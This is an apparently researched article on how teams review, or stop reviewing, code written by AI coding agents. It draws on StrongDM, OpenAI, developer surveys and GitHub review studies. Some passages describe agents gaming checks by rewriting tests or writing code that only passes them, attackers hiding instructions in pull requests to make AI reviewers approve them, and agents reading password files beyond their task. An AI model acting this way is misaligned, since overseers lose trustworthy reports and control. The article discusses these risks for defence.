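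The clearest gain at these companies is speed. Stark reports that the median wait for a first approval at Ona fell from 2 hours 49 minutes to under 5 minutes after an AI reviewer began approving low-risk changes. A person there still clicks the merge button. The engineers at Rootly, which makes software for handling outages, rely mostly on releasing features gradually. They told InfoQ (2026) that the real review happens while they turn a feature on for their own team, then a handful of customers, then 10%, then everyone. This finds faults that no one reading the code would have spotted, but it lets a few customers encounter them first.

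### Who understands the whole program

The Claude Code team argues that nobody needs a complete mental model of the product because an engineer who has to understand some part of the code can ask Claude to explain it. The explanation takes a few minutes and describes the code as it is that day. Fung says engineers used to look for the person who wrote the code, and now they ask Claude first.

The pseudonymous critic claudenews (2026) replies in *Claude Code Is Getting Harder to Hold in Your Head* that getting by without a full mental model most of the time doesn't mean engineers don't need one. The critic asks how anyone would detect a confidently wrong explanation if Claude both writes the code and explains it. Engineers can test part of an explanation by running the program, but they can't easily test a claim that nothing else depends on a function. If that claim is wrong, a small repair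 to the function can break something elsewhere.

Claude also can't explain reasons nobody wrote down. It can report that the sales page filters by order date, but not that the managers wanted payment dates because their bonuses depend on them. Danjou thinks this kind of unwritten company knowledge is the one thing he will never be able to hand over to agents. A written intent or plan would preserve some of it, which is another reason to prefer Anthropic's playbook to the Claude Code team's lighter habits.

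People also learned the code by reviewing it. Thoughtworks' *The code review is dead... long live the code review* warns that without review, companies may end up with developers who can prompt an agent but can't judge a design. The consultancy suggests that a senior and a junior engineer work together with an agent. That would probably teach more than comments on a diff, but it takes two people's time for the whole task, and the new process is meant to save time.

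The Claude Code team relies on lighter methods. Most members work in open channels where anyone can see what others are building. The team also has a norm, "You land it, you own it", which means that whoever merges a small or medium change usually fixes it if it breaks. This gives them a reason to learn the code, though perhaps only after it has failed.

The team's process still depends on people who know particular parts of the code well. To build the AI reviewer's test set, engineers familiar with the relevant code confirmed each past bug and its location. The team doesn't need anyone who understands all of Claude Code, but if nobody understood the billing code, the team couldn't reliably tell whether the AI reviewer was right about it.

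## The view that nobody needs to read the code

Some developers don't read agent-written code, whatever its risk tier, and judge it only by what the software does when it runs. Vendors and commentators call this a "dark factory". In *「ソフトウェアファクトリー」とは結局何か*, 一色 (2026) traces the name to factories where robots work with the lights off.

The best-documented examples are a three-person team at StrongDM, a security software company, and a small team at OpenAI. Both built working software this way, but neither seems to have published a failure rate, and the OpenAI team still reads some of its code after merging it.

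### StrongDM's two rules

StrongDM's software controls who can access a company's systems. Its co-founder Justin McCarthy and two colleagues formed an AI team on 14 July 2025 and decided within the first hour to write no code by hand. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, McCarthy (2026) gives the team's rules as "Code must not be written by humans" and "Code must not be reviewed by humans".

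Willison (2026) visited the team in October and reports in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* that it already had a working agent system and many simulated users to test its software. The software managed people's permissions across services such as Slack and Google Drive. Willison thought security software was the kind people would be least likely to build from unreviewed AI code. One component that the team later released has about 32,000 lines.

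The method is expensive. McCarthy writes that a team spending less than $1,000 a day per engineer on tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for, has "room for improvement". Willison works this out as $20,000 a month per engineer and says the approach interests him far less at that price.

Delinea (2026), another security company, completed its purchase of StrongDM in March. The AI team still seems active, since on 28 September it updated StrongDM's *Weather Report* (2026), a log of the models it uses for each job. One of the jobs is security review, so an AI model probably inspects the code. McCarthy doesn't say how many customers use software from the factory or how often it has failed. The project is therefore evidence that three people can build such software without reading the code, but not that the software is secure.

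### OpenAI's million lines

In late August 2025, three engineers at OpenAI started a product in an empty repository and left all the coding to Codex. Lopopolo (2026) reports in *Harness engineering* that five months later the repository held about a million lines from roughly 1,500 merged pull requests. Hundreds of OpenAI employees had used the product, and a few outsiders were testing it. Lopopolo estimates that the project took a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand, although he found the first month and a half ten times slower.

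People could review pull requests but didn't have to. A careful reader covering 400 lines an hour, the rate assumed earlier, would need 2,500 hours to read a million lines. That is nearly all the working time of three engineers for five months, so the team could not have read everything and also done its other work.

In *Extreme Harness Engineering for Token Billionaires*, an April 2026 interview on the Latent Space podcast, Lopopolo said that most human review now happens after the merge. He looks at a sample of the code to learn where the agents are struggling, as the technical lead of a 500-person group might. A person also starts each release and approves a quick trial of the app before users get it. The phrase "0% human review" in the interview's full title is therefore an exaggeration.

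At first, the agent writing the code accepted every comment from the AI reviewers, and some changes never reached a final version. The team then let the agent dispute comments and told the reviewers to lean toward merging.

The code did get worse in the way critics of unread code predict. Codex copied whatever patterns it found, including bad ones, and for a time the team spent every Friday cleaning up. The team later wrote down its principles and set background agents to find violations and propose small repairs, most of which a person can review in under a minute. Lopopolo doesn't know how well the design will hold together over several years. Tessl (2026), summarising a conversation with him in June, reports that new engineers made the team faster within two weeks, so newcomers can evidently work on this code. It is less clear how they would cope with a fault the agents couldn't fix.

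Lopopolo warned on the podcast that the approach may not suit other projects. The agents had no old code to work around, and the app doesn't need to be as reliable as infrastructure. OpenAI also doesn't limit how much its staff use its models. He considers it almost negligent to use less than a billion tokens a day, which Latent Space prices at roughly $2,000 to $3,000.

### Monperrus's case against human review

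In *The End of Code Review*, Martin Monperrus, a researcher at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, calls it a dead end to have agents write code and people review it. He argues that reviewers who can't keep up approve whatever looks right, so the team waits for reviews that give it no assurance. He would have independent agents review the code instead.

He presents no new experiment, and some of his evidence is weaker than it sounds. His main benchmark measures whether agents' repairs pass tests, a lower standard than being fit to merge. He cites Sadowski and colleagues for his claim that review takes 10% to 15% of developers' working hours, but their median of 2.6 hours is 6.5% of a 40-hour week. He also calls agents' reviews "deterministic", but the Claude Code team's AI reviewer kept finding old problems that it had missed on earlier passes. He acknowledges that an attacker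 can hide instructions in a pull request that persuade an AI reviewer to approve it. Human reviewers don't face this danger, and no complete defence against it exists.

Despite his title, Monperrus would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new kinds of architecture, and regulated code for which a named person must be legally accountable. In practice, his position is closer to the Claude Code team's than to StrongDM's. In *Agents Supersede the Reviewer, Not the Review*, Crosley agrees that agents have taken over finding defects but thinks Monperrus goes too far in announcing the end of review itself.

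### A hidden test at work

A team that doesn't read code has to specify what it wants and then check that the software does it. StrongDM's agents can start from a formal specification, a few sentences, a screenshot or an existing program, according to StrongDM's *The Principles*. Checking was harder, because an agent can rewrite a test that is stored with the code, or write code that does nothing except pass the test. McCarthy's example is a function that contains only `return true`.

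To solve this problem, the team wrote scenarios, which describe something a user does from start to finish, and often stored them outside the codebase. Willison compares this to hiring an outside team of testers.

In an invented example, an agent has to write the function that decides whether an employee may open a folder. The agent also writes a test that checks that Ana from the finance team can open the finance folder. The agent never sees this scenario: "Ben moves from finance to marketing on Monday. On Tuesday, he can't open the finance folder, but Ana still can."

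| What the agent's code does | Agent's own test | Hidden scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Lets everyone in | Passes | Fails, because Ben gets in |
| Checks the team recorded at the employee's first login | Passes | Fails, because Ben gets in |
| Checks the employee's current team | Passes | Passes |

Anyone reading the first version would reject it in seconds. The fault in the second is much easier to miss, because the code does check the employee's team, and readers will notice the problem only if they ask where that information came from. The scenario catches both faults without anyone reading the diff.

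But too much feedback reveals the scenario to the agent. StrongDM keeps the agents working until the scenarios pass. An agent told that "Ben opened the finance folder" could just block Ben. The team would need new scenarios, with different people and folders, to check whether the agent had fixed the real problem.

Testing Ben's move also requires services to run the test on. StrongDM's agents used public documentation to build imitations of Okta (a login service), Slack, Google Drive and other products. According to StrongDM's *Digital Twin Universe*, the team compares each copy with the real service until it stops finding differences, and can then run thousands of scenarios an hour. A difference the team missed could still hide a problem. If the real login service took ten minutes to pass on Ben's transfer and the copy did it instantly, the scenario would pass even though, in practice, Ben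 could still open the folder for ten minutes.

An AI model helps judge the results, and the team measures what fraction of runs would probably satisfy a user. This suits software whose answers vary, but the fraction doesn't show how serious the failures are. If 990 of 1,000 runs are satisfactory, the other ten might produce clumsy messages, or they might show payroll data to people who shouldn't see it.

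After release, monitoring has to catch what the tests missed, and repairs have to be quick. OpenAI's agents can read the app's logs and respond to alerts. Lopopolo told Latent Space that when a missing time limit on a network call set off an alert, he had Codex add the limit and update the reliability rules to require one on every such call. His team rarely holds up a merge, because "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". That is reasonable for an internal app, but less so for Ben's folder, because he might already have read the files by the time the mistake is corrected.

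### Why an agent isn't quite a compiler

Most programmers write in a language such as C or Rust and let a compiler translate it into machine instructions, which almost nobody reads. People who don't read agent-written code often say they have moved up one more level of abstraction in the same way. In *What’s the Purpose of PRs in the Age of AI?*, Bennison (2026), who still reviews code, makes a similar comparison with Python, which spares programmers from deciding where in memory to store things.

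Programmers trust compilers largely because they have found that checking the output is rarely worth the time, and the comparison is fair to the extent that agents are getting more reliable too. But a programming language's definition settles what a program means, so everyone can agree on whether the compiler translated it correctly. An instruction like "Add a date filter" has no such definition, so one agent could filter by order date and another by payment date, and both would have followed it.

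A programmer also keeps the source code and can compile it again. Instructions to an agent usually leave out most of the decisions that go into the code it writes, so that code is the only complete record of them.

Both teams have experimented with keeping the specification rather than the code. StrongDM released its coding agent as three documents, with no code, for other people's agents to build from. OpenAI's team did much the same with Symphony, its system for managing many agents. One agent wrote the specification, a second built the program from it, and a third compared the result with the original program and corrected the specification. They repeated this until the copies matched closely. The process requires a finished program to compare with, which a new product doesn't have.

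Replacing old software is therefore a more promising use of the method. Mechanical Orchard's *The Software Dark Factory* promotes it for this purpose. An old system that still runs can provide the expected output for nearly any input, although some of those outputs will be wrong because of the system's bugs.

StrongDM's *Techniques* describes treating code like the weights of an AI model, the millions of numbers that determine what the model does, and judging it only by how it behaves. This analogy is better than the compiler one, because nobody expects a guarantee from a model that has passed its tests. But people ignore weights because they can't read them. A person who can read code, or an AI reviewer, can notice a missing login check even if no test covers it.

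### Where individual developers still look

Most developers who have stopped reading every line still check something. In *Human PR Review Is Next*, Martin (2026) concedes that "it isn't safe to stop reading code" but treats not reading it as a fixed constraint, accepted in exchange for writing code faster. For a service that reports live American football scores, Martin would write the requirements and have agents turn them into tests that the scores match the game, no passwords leak, and answers arrive within 200 milliseconds. Models from different companies would review the code, and Martin would then try to break the service as a customer might.

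Martin doesn't read the tests line by line either, and relies on automated checks to catch bad ones. Danjou does read them, because he thinks a generated test that nobody understands is worse than no test. Danjou's habit seems wiser, since a team that doesn't read the code has little besides its tests to rely on.

Peter Steinberger, a developer quoted in *Read the code* (2026), watches the code go by and sometimes looks at key parts, but doesn't read most of it. The post's author reads everything and says skimming takes hardly any time. Both may be describing their own work accurately, since Steinberger runs many agents at once.

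Willison has stopped reviewing every line, even in production software, and feels guilty about it. He reassures himself that as a manager he relied on software from other teams, though those teams could at least explain their choices when something broke. By August, Willison (2026) was arguing that reading every line had never been the best way to check a change.

Others look at the plan. In techtrenches.dev's *AI Coding Pipeline*, the author checks the plan after agents have approved it but before they write the code, and usually finds that something is missing. The article describes 17 pull requests that needed 32 corrections after the agents had written the code, including for wrong icons and colors. An AI reviewer caught a much worse fault, which would have let any user write in anyone's chat.

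### Prototypes, internal tools and paying customers

Not reading the code is easiest to justify when a failure would waste only the developer's own time. *No, I Don't Read My Code* describes something its author built to show how useful a set of data was. The author was uncomfortable with having only a surface-level understanding of the code, but it was enough for that purpose. Nakazawa sometimes ships code without studying it closely if the tests and structure look good and the code is in a less critical area that is easy to change.

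A company with paying customers can also have plenty of software that its customers never use. In Sentry's *We have a Slopware Factory*, an employee of the error-monitoring company asks its in-house agent to delete an abandoned experiment. The employee glances at the diff, approves it and turns on automatic merging, half expecting to find a mistake later. The job takes five minutes and costs $1.32. The experiment was part of the agent itself, so this isn't an example of unread code in the product Sentry sells.

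freee, a Japanese business software company, is aiming for what it calls a "Selective Dark Factory", in which it chooses the points where people make decisions. It finds the method effective where specifications and business rules already exist in writing, according to 一色.

StrongDM is the hardest case to defend, because a fault in access software can expose customers' data. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) argues that the company's rules upend the usual way of assigning responsibility for software, and that regulation isn't ready for them. Customers can't tell from using a product whether anyone has read its code, so they should at least be able to find out if nobody has.

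### Faults that nobody thought to specify

The main objection to relying on tests is that they cover only what someone thought of. A hidden scenario catches the wrong date in the sales filter only if the person who wrote it realised there were two dates to choose from. Someone reading the diff would at least see `order_date` and might ask why it was used.

People who have stopped reading the code have several replies. StrongDM looks for missing cases by replaying past incidents, simulating hostile users and interviewing customers. OpenAI's team turns failures into written rules. Martin keeps humans in charge of the requirements and accepts the remaining risk. Once the checks pass, he knows of nothing left to fix, which is "not the same as nothing to fix". He hasn't fully worked out how to keep the requirements accurate at this speed, and expects that to be the next bottleneck. Monperrus thinks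 architecture should be handled in design documents rather than in the review of each change.

These replies are fairly convincing for faults that somebody will notice. A missing time limit eventually sets off an alert, and the team can prevent the next one. But a sales page that filters by the wrong date shows believable totals every month, and the managers may not notice until their bonuses are wrong. Writing down open questions first, as Anthropic's playbook advises, would reduce this risk with little effort, but only if a person or the agent recognised that there was a choice.

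## What developers say about reading agent-written code

Most developers say a person checks AI-written code before it is merged, and very few say they never check. But many admit to checking in a hurry or approving changes they don't fully understand. The best-known surveys come from companies that sell code-checking tools, and some headlines have made the results sound worse than they are.

### What "48% always check" means

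The most quoted figure comes from Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026). In October 2025, Sonar, which sells software that scans code for faults, surveyed 1,149 people, mostly software engineers, who had used AI at work in the past year. It asked how far they agreed with the statement "I always check my AI-generated or assisted code before committing it."

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
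| Completely agree | 48% |
| Somewhat agree | 27% |
| Neither agree nor disagree | 11% |
| Somewhat disagree | 11% |
| Completely disagree | 3% |

In its online summary, Sonar reduced this to "only 48% always verify it before committing". ITPro went further in the headline of *So much for ‘trust but verify’*, saying that nearly half of software developers "don't check AI-generated code".

The answers don't support that headline. Three quarters of respondents agreed with the statement at least somewhat. Because the statement includes the word "always", even a developer who disagrees with it may check nine changes out of ten. Someone who never checks anything ought to disagree completely, and only 3% of respondents disagreed completely.

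Knowing that 48% of developers always check isn't enough to work out how many changes go unchecked. In a company of 100 developers who all make the same number of changes, 48 might check every change. If the other 52 each fail to check one change in fifty, about 1% of the company's changes go unchecked, compared with 52% if they never check.

Of the developers surveyed, 38% said that reviewing AI-generated code takes more effort than reviewing a colleague's, while 27% said it takes less. ITPro's headline also says that 38% blame the extra time it takes to review AI's code, but the question was about effort, and a developer can find reviewing harder and still do it every time.

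The 96% in Sonar's survey who "don't fully trust" AI code to work correctly are everyone except the 4% who completely agreed that they trust it, so they include people who trust it a good deal. Many careful engineers wouldn't completely trust their own code either. Sonar also found that 95% spend at least some effort "reviewing, testing, and correcting" AI output, but that includes anyone who runs the tests without reading the code.

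The survey is also too old to show what respondents do with agents now. In October 2025, only 25% said that their team or company used agents regularly, and another 39% had experimented with them, so many of the answers must describe completion tools and chatbots. In the same survey, 36% said they had become more rigorous about code quality in their reviews because of AI, and 12% said they had become less rigorous.

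### Merging code without fully understanding it

In November 2026, TestMu AI, which sells software testing tools, published a press release titled *81% of Software Teams Have Merged AI-Written Code They Didn't Fully Understand*. In the body of the release, the 81% figure covers "code or tests", but the title and TechRadar's coverage mention only code. Among developers alone, the figure was 93%.

Like Sonar's "always", this measure is sensitive to a single lapse. A developer who skipped one check can't completely agree that she always checks, and if she once merged a function she only half understood, her team counts toward the 81%. A large team is also more likely than a small one to have done this at least once, even if its members are equally careful.

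ap Verlag's *81 Prozent liefern Code aus, den sie nicht verstehen*, a German summary of the survey, reports that 19% of teams regularly merge code they don't understand and 33% do so occasionally. The remaining 29% of teams in the 81% total have done so more rarely. The share that does this regularly is still large, but it is much smaller than the share that has ever done it.

The press release gives no equivalent figure for human-written code. Bacchelli and Bird found in 2013 that understanding a change was the hardest part of reviewing it, so plenty of teams had probably merged a colleague's code without fully understanding it, too.

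TestMu AI also compared teams that use one AI model to score another's output with teams that don't. Of the teams with an AI judge, 29% regularly merged AI output they didn't understand, against 15% of the others. TechRadar dropped the word "regularly" and presented the higher figure as a result of using the judge. The cause could easily run the other way, since teams with more AI output than they can follow have the most reason to get an AI judge. The press release doesn't give the size of either group. A gap of 14 points would be unlikely to arise by chance with 100 teams in each group, but it could with 50.

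ap Verlag reports that 81% of teams had merged AI output they didn't fully understand, and the share was the same among teams in which a person approves every AI-generated test. Human approval didn't seem to help much. The question covered only whether teams had ever done this, so those with human approval might still do it less often.

### Four ways of not reading

Much of the confusion comes from the word "check". Suppose an agent has built the date filter for the sales page and used the order date, when the managers wanted the payment date. The developer could handle the finished change in several ways:

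| What she does | Does she catch the wrong date? | Can she say she checked? |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the tests and tries the page, but never opens the diff | Only if the totals look odd | Yes |
| Skims the diff | Probably not | Yes |
| Reads every line, but doesn't know how the managers use the page | Probably not | Yes |
| Leaves the diff to a colleague | It depends on the colleague | No, but she can say that her team did |

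A LeadDev survey published in November 2026 comes closest to separating these. It was sponsored by CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, and covered 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe, 325 of whom finished it. Of these respondents, 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it (Kerner, 2026). But 58% said they understand the code's intent without understanding every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests.

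The 11% come closest in this survey to not reading the code. Whether the 58% are a problem depends on what review is for. They don't meet the standard in the Rust project's policy, which requires both author and reviewer to understand AI-created code fully. The Claude Code team would be much less worried, because it wants people to judge the purpose of a change and has AI reviewers check most of the lines.

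LeadDev also asked respondents to compare AI-generated changes with human-written ones, which makes its result more useful than TestMu AI's. Only 26% were very confident that they understand AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. The other 74% presumably include people who were fairly confident, so the result doesn't show that three quarters of engineers fail to understand AI-generated changes. The answers about context are more troubling. Only 18% said that reviewers regularly know enough to judge how a change affects the rest of the system, and 68% said that reviewers don't consistently know which changes need a closer look. Without knowing that, a team can't safely skim the routine changes and concentrate on the risky ones.

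The clearest evidence of skimming comes from the survey by Newman and colleagues, which 2,590 developers at one large software company answered in July and August 2026. Of these, 35% said that at least half the time their own reviews were less thorough than they wanted. Among those who could compare, 47% said this happened more often than before AI-assisted coding, and 19% said less often. The causes include oversized pull requests, which 47% met at least half the time, and pressure to review faster, which 41% felt at least half the time. One interviewee said that pull request authors "want an approval, they don't want a review".

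"As thorough as I wanted" is a personal standard, though. A reviewer who used to study every line may be unhappy with a review that would satisfy a less careful colleague. Some of the 35% may also be skipping details on purpose, since 71% of respondents said their reviews had shifted toward higher-level concerns such as design and intent.

Authors sometimes understand no more than the reviewers do. In the same survey, 24% of respondents said that at least half the time, the author couldn't explain or justify a change. 49% said this happened more often than before, and 26% said it happened less often.

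Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 users of coding agents how they verify the results. More respondents compared the output with the requirements (63%) than inspected diffs (56%). Some of the other 44% may read the finished files in an editor, but many probably judge the software only by what it does. Most respondents (69%) agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with agents.

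In that survey, 21% relied on another developer to check the work. This is sensible if the other developer knows it, but the risk is that each counts on the other. The first may submit the code unread because a colleague will review it, and the colleague may only skim it, assuming the first has read it. Both could truthfully say that the team reviews its code, even though neither has read it carefully. One of Newman and colleagues' interviewees described developers who "push out what the agent said, and then ping people for code reviews". Another said that reviewers could once go easy on someone with a good record, but now have to examine every pull request as though an intern had written it.

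In LeadDev's survey, 47% said that their organisation relies on AI coding agents to review the code that those agents wrote, and 82% said that theirs reviews most or all AI code by hand. If the same respondents answered both questions, at least 29% must work in organisations that do both. The survey also found that 74% said a person always or usually verifies what an AI reviewer flags. That catches false alarms, but not problems that the AI reviewer missed. Only 12% of Wu and colleagues' respondents said that they rely on another AI tool to check an agent's work, but they were describing their own habits rather than their organisation's.

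An earlier 2026 report from LeadDev found that 57% of organisations require manual human review of all AI-generated code. In the November survey, only 14% of respondents said their organisation has clearly defined and consistently applied standards for such reviews. Another 42% said their organisation applies its guidelines inconsistently, and 42% said it leaves the matter to each team. If nobody has said what a review involves, a developer may satisfy the requirement by scrolling through the diff for ten seconds.

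Even a developer who reads all the code can miss part of what an agent did. While it works, an agent may ask permission to run a command, install a package or open a file. Wu and colleagues found that among developers who read most or all of an agent's code with care, 61% often allowed at least one kind of action without looking closely. An agent that reads a file of passwords while building a date filter can still produce a diff with nothing wrong in it. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents allowed actions without looking closely more often than those who didn't, perhaps because they use agents more and have seen more go wrong.

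### Who ran the surveys, and which way the answers lean

Developers may say they read more agent-written code than they do. Responsible engineers are expected to read code before shipping it, so someone who approved a 2,000-line change during a meeting may not want to admit it, even anonymously. They may also remember opening the diff but forget how little of it they read.

Developers can admit to their team's bad habits more easily than to their own, but they don't know how closely each colleague reads the code. The 82% in LeadDev's survey who reported manual review of most or all AI code included engineering leaders, some of whom presumably know the official process better than what happens in practice.

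Most sponsors benefit from the opposite impression, that developers are letting unchecked code through and need help.

| Survey | When | Who answered | What the sponsor sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar | October 2025 | 1,149 people in technology jobs | Code-scanning tools |
| LeadDev and CodeRabbit | Published November 2026 | 377 engineers and leaders | AI code review (CodeRabbit) |
| TestMu AI | July–October 2026 | Testers, developers and quality leads | Testing tools |
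| BairesDev | August 2026 | 705 developers | Outsourced software development |
| Newman and colleagues | July–August 2026 | 2,590 developers at one company | Coding agents and AI review (Microsoft) |
| Wu and colleagues | August–September 2026 | 203 users of coding agents | Nothing (two universities) |

A sponsor can get an alarming survey result without inventing anything. Sonar wrote a statement with "always" in it, reported only the strongest answer, and put its product in the last chapter. It also says in its summary that users of its product are 44% less likely to have outages caused by AI-generated code. New Relic, whose survey found that most teams often ship code without checking it line by line, sells monitoring software, which teams need once they have shipped unread code.

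CodeRabbit's interests are more mixed, because it gains if companies worry about review but also if they trust AI to do it. Harjot Gill, its chief executive, told Kerner that nobody can read so much code line by line, "so people skim". This is his explanation, not a survey result. He also said that most of CodeRabbit's own low-risk changes ship without human review.

Recruitment can push the results the other way. Sonar invited developers partly from its own user community, and people who take part in a forum about code quality are probably more careful than average, so the 48% might have been lower in a more typical group. TestMu AI also drew on its own community, which includes many professional testers. Testers may be quick to notice output they don't understand, and they aren't always the people who decide whether to merge it.

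Surveys by groups that don't sell checking tools had broadly similar results, so vendors probably didn't invent the problem. According to Inc. Russia, a survey by BairesDev, which supplies companies with developers, found that 67% of respondents were spending more time checking AI output than a year earlier, and 52% were spending more time fixing its mistakes. BairesDev has its own commercial interest in this result, since it suggests that companies still need plenty of developers.

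Developers can also spend more time checking code while reading it less closely. Suppose a developer used to spend five hours a week reviewing 1,000 lines and now spends seven hours on 3,000. She would correctly report spending more time on review, but she now gets through about 430 lines an hour instead of 200. In BairesDev's survey, the share of developers who use AI for at least half of their code rose from 12% to 42% in a year, so many of them probably have much more to check.

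Newman and colleagues found that developers who used AI review had no less difficulty keeping up with the volume of pull requests. Their study is the hardest to dismiss as marketing, because this result doesn't help Microsoft, which sells AI review through GitHub. Three of the four authors work at Microsoft, and the fourth did the research as an intern there.

However, their sample probably makes reading look more common than it is. They invited people who had commented on a repository in the previous six weeks, so people who approve changes without commenting were less likely to be invited. About 9% of those invited gave usable answers. The interviews lean toward complaints because the researchers mostly sought people with the heaviest reviewing loads. Some interviewees described code authors who handled their comments badly or kept repeating the same mistakes. In the broader survey, more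 respondents said these problems had become rarer since AI-assisted coding began than said they had become more common.

Wu and colleagues have no commercial interest in the results, but their sample is small and not random. They advertised mainly through LinkedIn and then used Prolific, a service that pays people to take part in research. Participants could receive $6. Of 583 submissions, the researchers kept 203. They rejected 251 that were completed too quickly, 43 duplicates, and five from respondents who identified themselves as bots or language models. Another rejected response included an answer that began "A strong survey response would be:". A paid online survey with weaker screening could easily include dozens of answers from bots or language models, and a language model's answer to whether it always checks its code would probably be yes.

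## What review records show about who looked at agent-written changes

In public GitHub records from 2025, 61% of agent-written pull requests show no review of any kind. In projects where researchers could compare the two, people took part in reviewing human-written changes only slightly more often than agent-written ones, though the 61% figure is quoted as evidence that nobody checks agents' work. The clearer difference is that the only person involved in an agent-written change is more often the developer who gave the agent its task. By June 2026, in prominent AI projects, a second person reviewed 71% of AI-marked changes and 79% of the others.

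### 61% unreviewed, but 30% against 31%

The 61% comes from Duma and colleagues, who studied 33,596 agent-written pull requests in repositories with at least 100 stars (GitHub's equivalent of likes). The pull requests came from AIDev, a public dataset of agents' work on GitHub that several other studies also use. They date from around the first seven months of 2025, so they describe the early days of coding agents. They are also a small part of the full dataset, which had 932,791 pull requests at that stage, according to *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026). *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the dataset has since grown to 2.7 million.

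The dataset also included human-written pull requests from some of the repositories, so Duma and colleagues could compare them with agent-written ones within the same projects. Each percentage below is a share of all pull requests in its column.

| | Agent-written, all repositories | Agent-written, shared repositories | Human-written, shared repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 |
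| No recorded review | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Only AI reviewers | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| At least one person took part | 15.9% | 30.1% | 30.8% |

In the shared repositories, people took part in reviewing 2,896 agent-written changes and 1,718 human-written ones, nearly the same share of each. Human-written changes were slightly more likely to have no recorded review.

The 61% is so much higher because most of the agent-written pull requests (23,980) are in the other repositories, for which the study has no human-written changes to compare. Subtracting the second column from the first shows that 74% of those pull requests had no recorded review and only 10% had a person take part in the review. People in those projects may rarely review each other's work either.

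Many of these projects are probably tiny. *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (Raida and Hou, 2026) covers 25,264 pull requests from the same dataset, all from May to July 2025. Projects with one to five contributors averaged 50 agent-written pull requests each in those three months, compared with 6 or 7 in larger projects. A few very active projects pull the average up, since the median was only one or two at every size. By these averages, 343 small projects supplied more than half of the pull requests, though the exact share is uncertain because the averages imply a total larger than the sample. A project's only active developer may have no colleague to ask for a review.

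Even in the shared repositories, people were the only reviewers of 16.5% of human-written changes, compared with 5.7% of agent-written ones. About a quarter of people's comments on agent-written changes were instructions to an agent, such as telling it to fix a test, compared with under 2% on human-written changes. AI reviewers wrote most of the comments on both kinds of change.

The gap between the 30% and 31% could also be larger if researchers counted differently. Duma and colleagues didn't adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) reports that Khelifi and colleagues compared only closed pull requests from AIDev repositories and found that people intervened in a smaller share of the agent-written ones.

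### How four studies would count the same change

Duma and colleagues found no recorded review for most agent-written changes, while Raida, using nearly the same data, found a person involved in practically all of them. A single developer both reviewed the agent's work and committed code to it in 78.9% of Raida's cases, and only reviewed it in another 9.8%. The remaining 11.3% involved several people.

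The contradiction arises mainly because Raida counts anyone who merged or closed a pull request as a participant. A developer who merges without opening the diff therefore appears as the person overseeing the agent. Some of the 78.9% may not have edited the code either, because if an agent commits under a developer's name, the developer would appear to be the committer.

Suppose an agent builds the date filter for the sales page and opens the pull request under the developer's own account. The studies' definitions imply the following counts:

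| What happens next | Duma and colleagues | Agarwal and colleagues | Amplifying | Raida |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She reads every line, writes nothing and merges it | No review | No review | No human reviewer | One person |
| She tells the agent in a comment to use the payment date, then merges it | A person took part | Reviewed by its author only | No human reviewer | One person |
| A colleague approves it without a comment, and she merges it | No review | Reviewed by someone else | Human-reviewed | Several people |

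Three of the studies miss the careful reading in the first row. Duma and colleagues count the colleague's silent approval in the third row as no review, because they class every pull request without comments as unreviewed. They acknowledge that maintainers may have inspected such changes.

The reasons for decisions often go unrecorded. Qi and colleagues studied pull requests in which agents tried to make software run faster, and found no stated reason for 61% of the rejections. A maintainer may well have looked at the code in many of those cases before closing the pull request.

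Duma and colleagues include pull requests that were never merged, so some of the unreviewed ones they count never shipped. The other 2026 figures below, from Agarwal and colleagues, Amplifying and others, cover only merged changes, so they are better evidence about code that ships.

### Whether the agent's operator counts as a reviewer

The biggest disagreement is over the developer who gave the agent its task. Agarwal and colleagues sorted merged changes by which people took part in the review, then averaged the results across projects:

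| People who took part | Agent-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the developer who invoked the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

Someone other than the author took part in reviewing 48% of human-written changes. For agent-written changes, the share is 25% if the developer who invoked the agent counts as the author, and 66% if the agent counts as the author and the developer as its reviewer. The researchers consider both ways of counting defensible.

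The 25% shows how often a second person looked, but the 66% is still somewhat informative. The developer who asked for the date filter knows what she wanted and didn't write the code, so she may notice a mistake she would have overlooked in her own work. But she may also be keen to finish the job, and she has only her own knowledge to draw on.

Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026) counts a review only if it comes from a person other than the pull request's author. GitHub's Copilot agent opens pull requests under its own account, so the developer who requested one can count as its reviewer. Claude Code usually works through the developer's account, so that developer's reading of the change wouldn't count. In Amplifying's spring sample, 78.3% of GitHub Copilot's merged pull requests had a human reviewer, compared with 33.3% of Claude Code's. The difference in accounts may explain some of that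 gap, but it can't explain all of it, because Devin also has its own account and its rate was only 41.7%.

Unmarked agent work causes a similar problem for the human-written baseline. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) separates agent-written pull requests that disclose the agent (10,779) from "silent" ones (27,842). A study that relied on disclosure would add the silent ones to the paper's 199,343 human-written pull requests, and about one in eight of the combined group would be an agent's. For this reason, *Who Approved This?* (2026), which studies a private repository at a financial technology start-up, calls changes that don't disclose an agent "unmarked" instead of human-written. Mixing agents' work into the baseline tends to make the two groups look more alike than they are.

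### Review became more common in late 2025

Agarwal and colleagues also have the best evidence on how review changed over time. They sampled repositories with at least ten stars and both agent-written and human-written pull requests, and downloaded the full history of 2,860 of them up to February 2026. In mid-2025, more than half of merged agent-written changes had no human review. By February 2026 that share had fallen to about 12%, slightly below the share for human-written changes, which stayed at about 14%.

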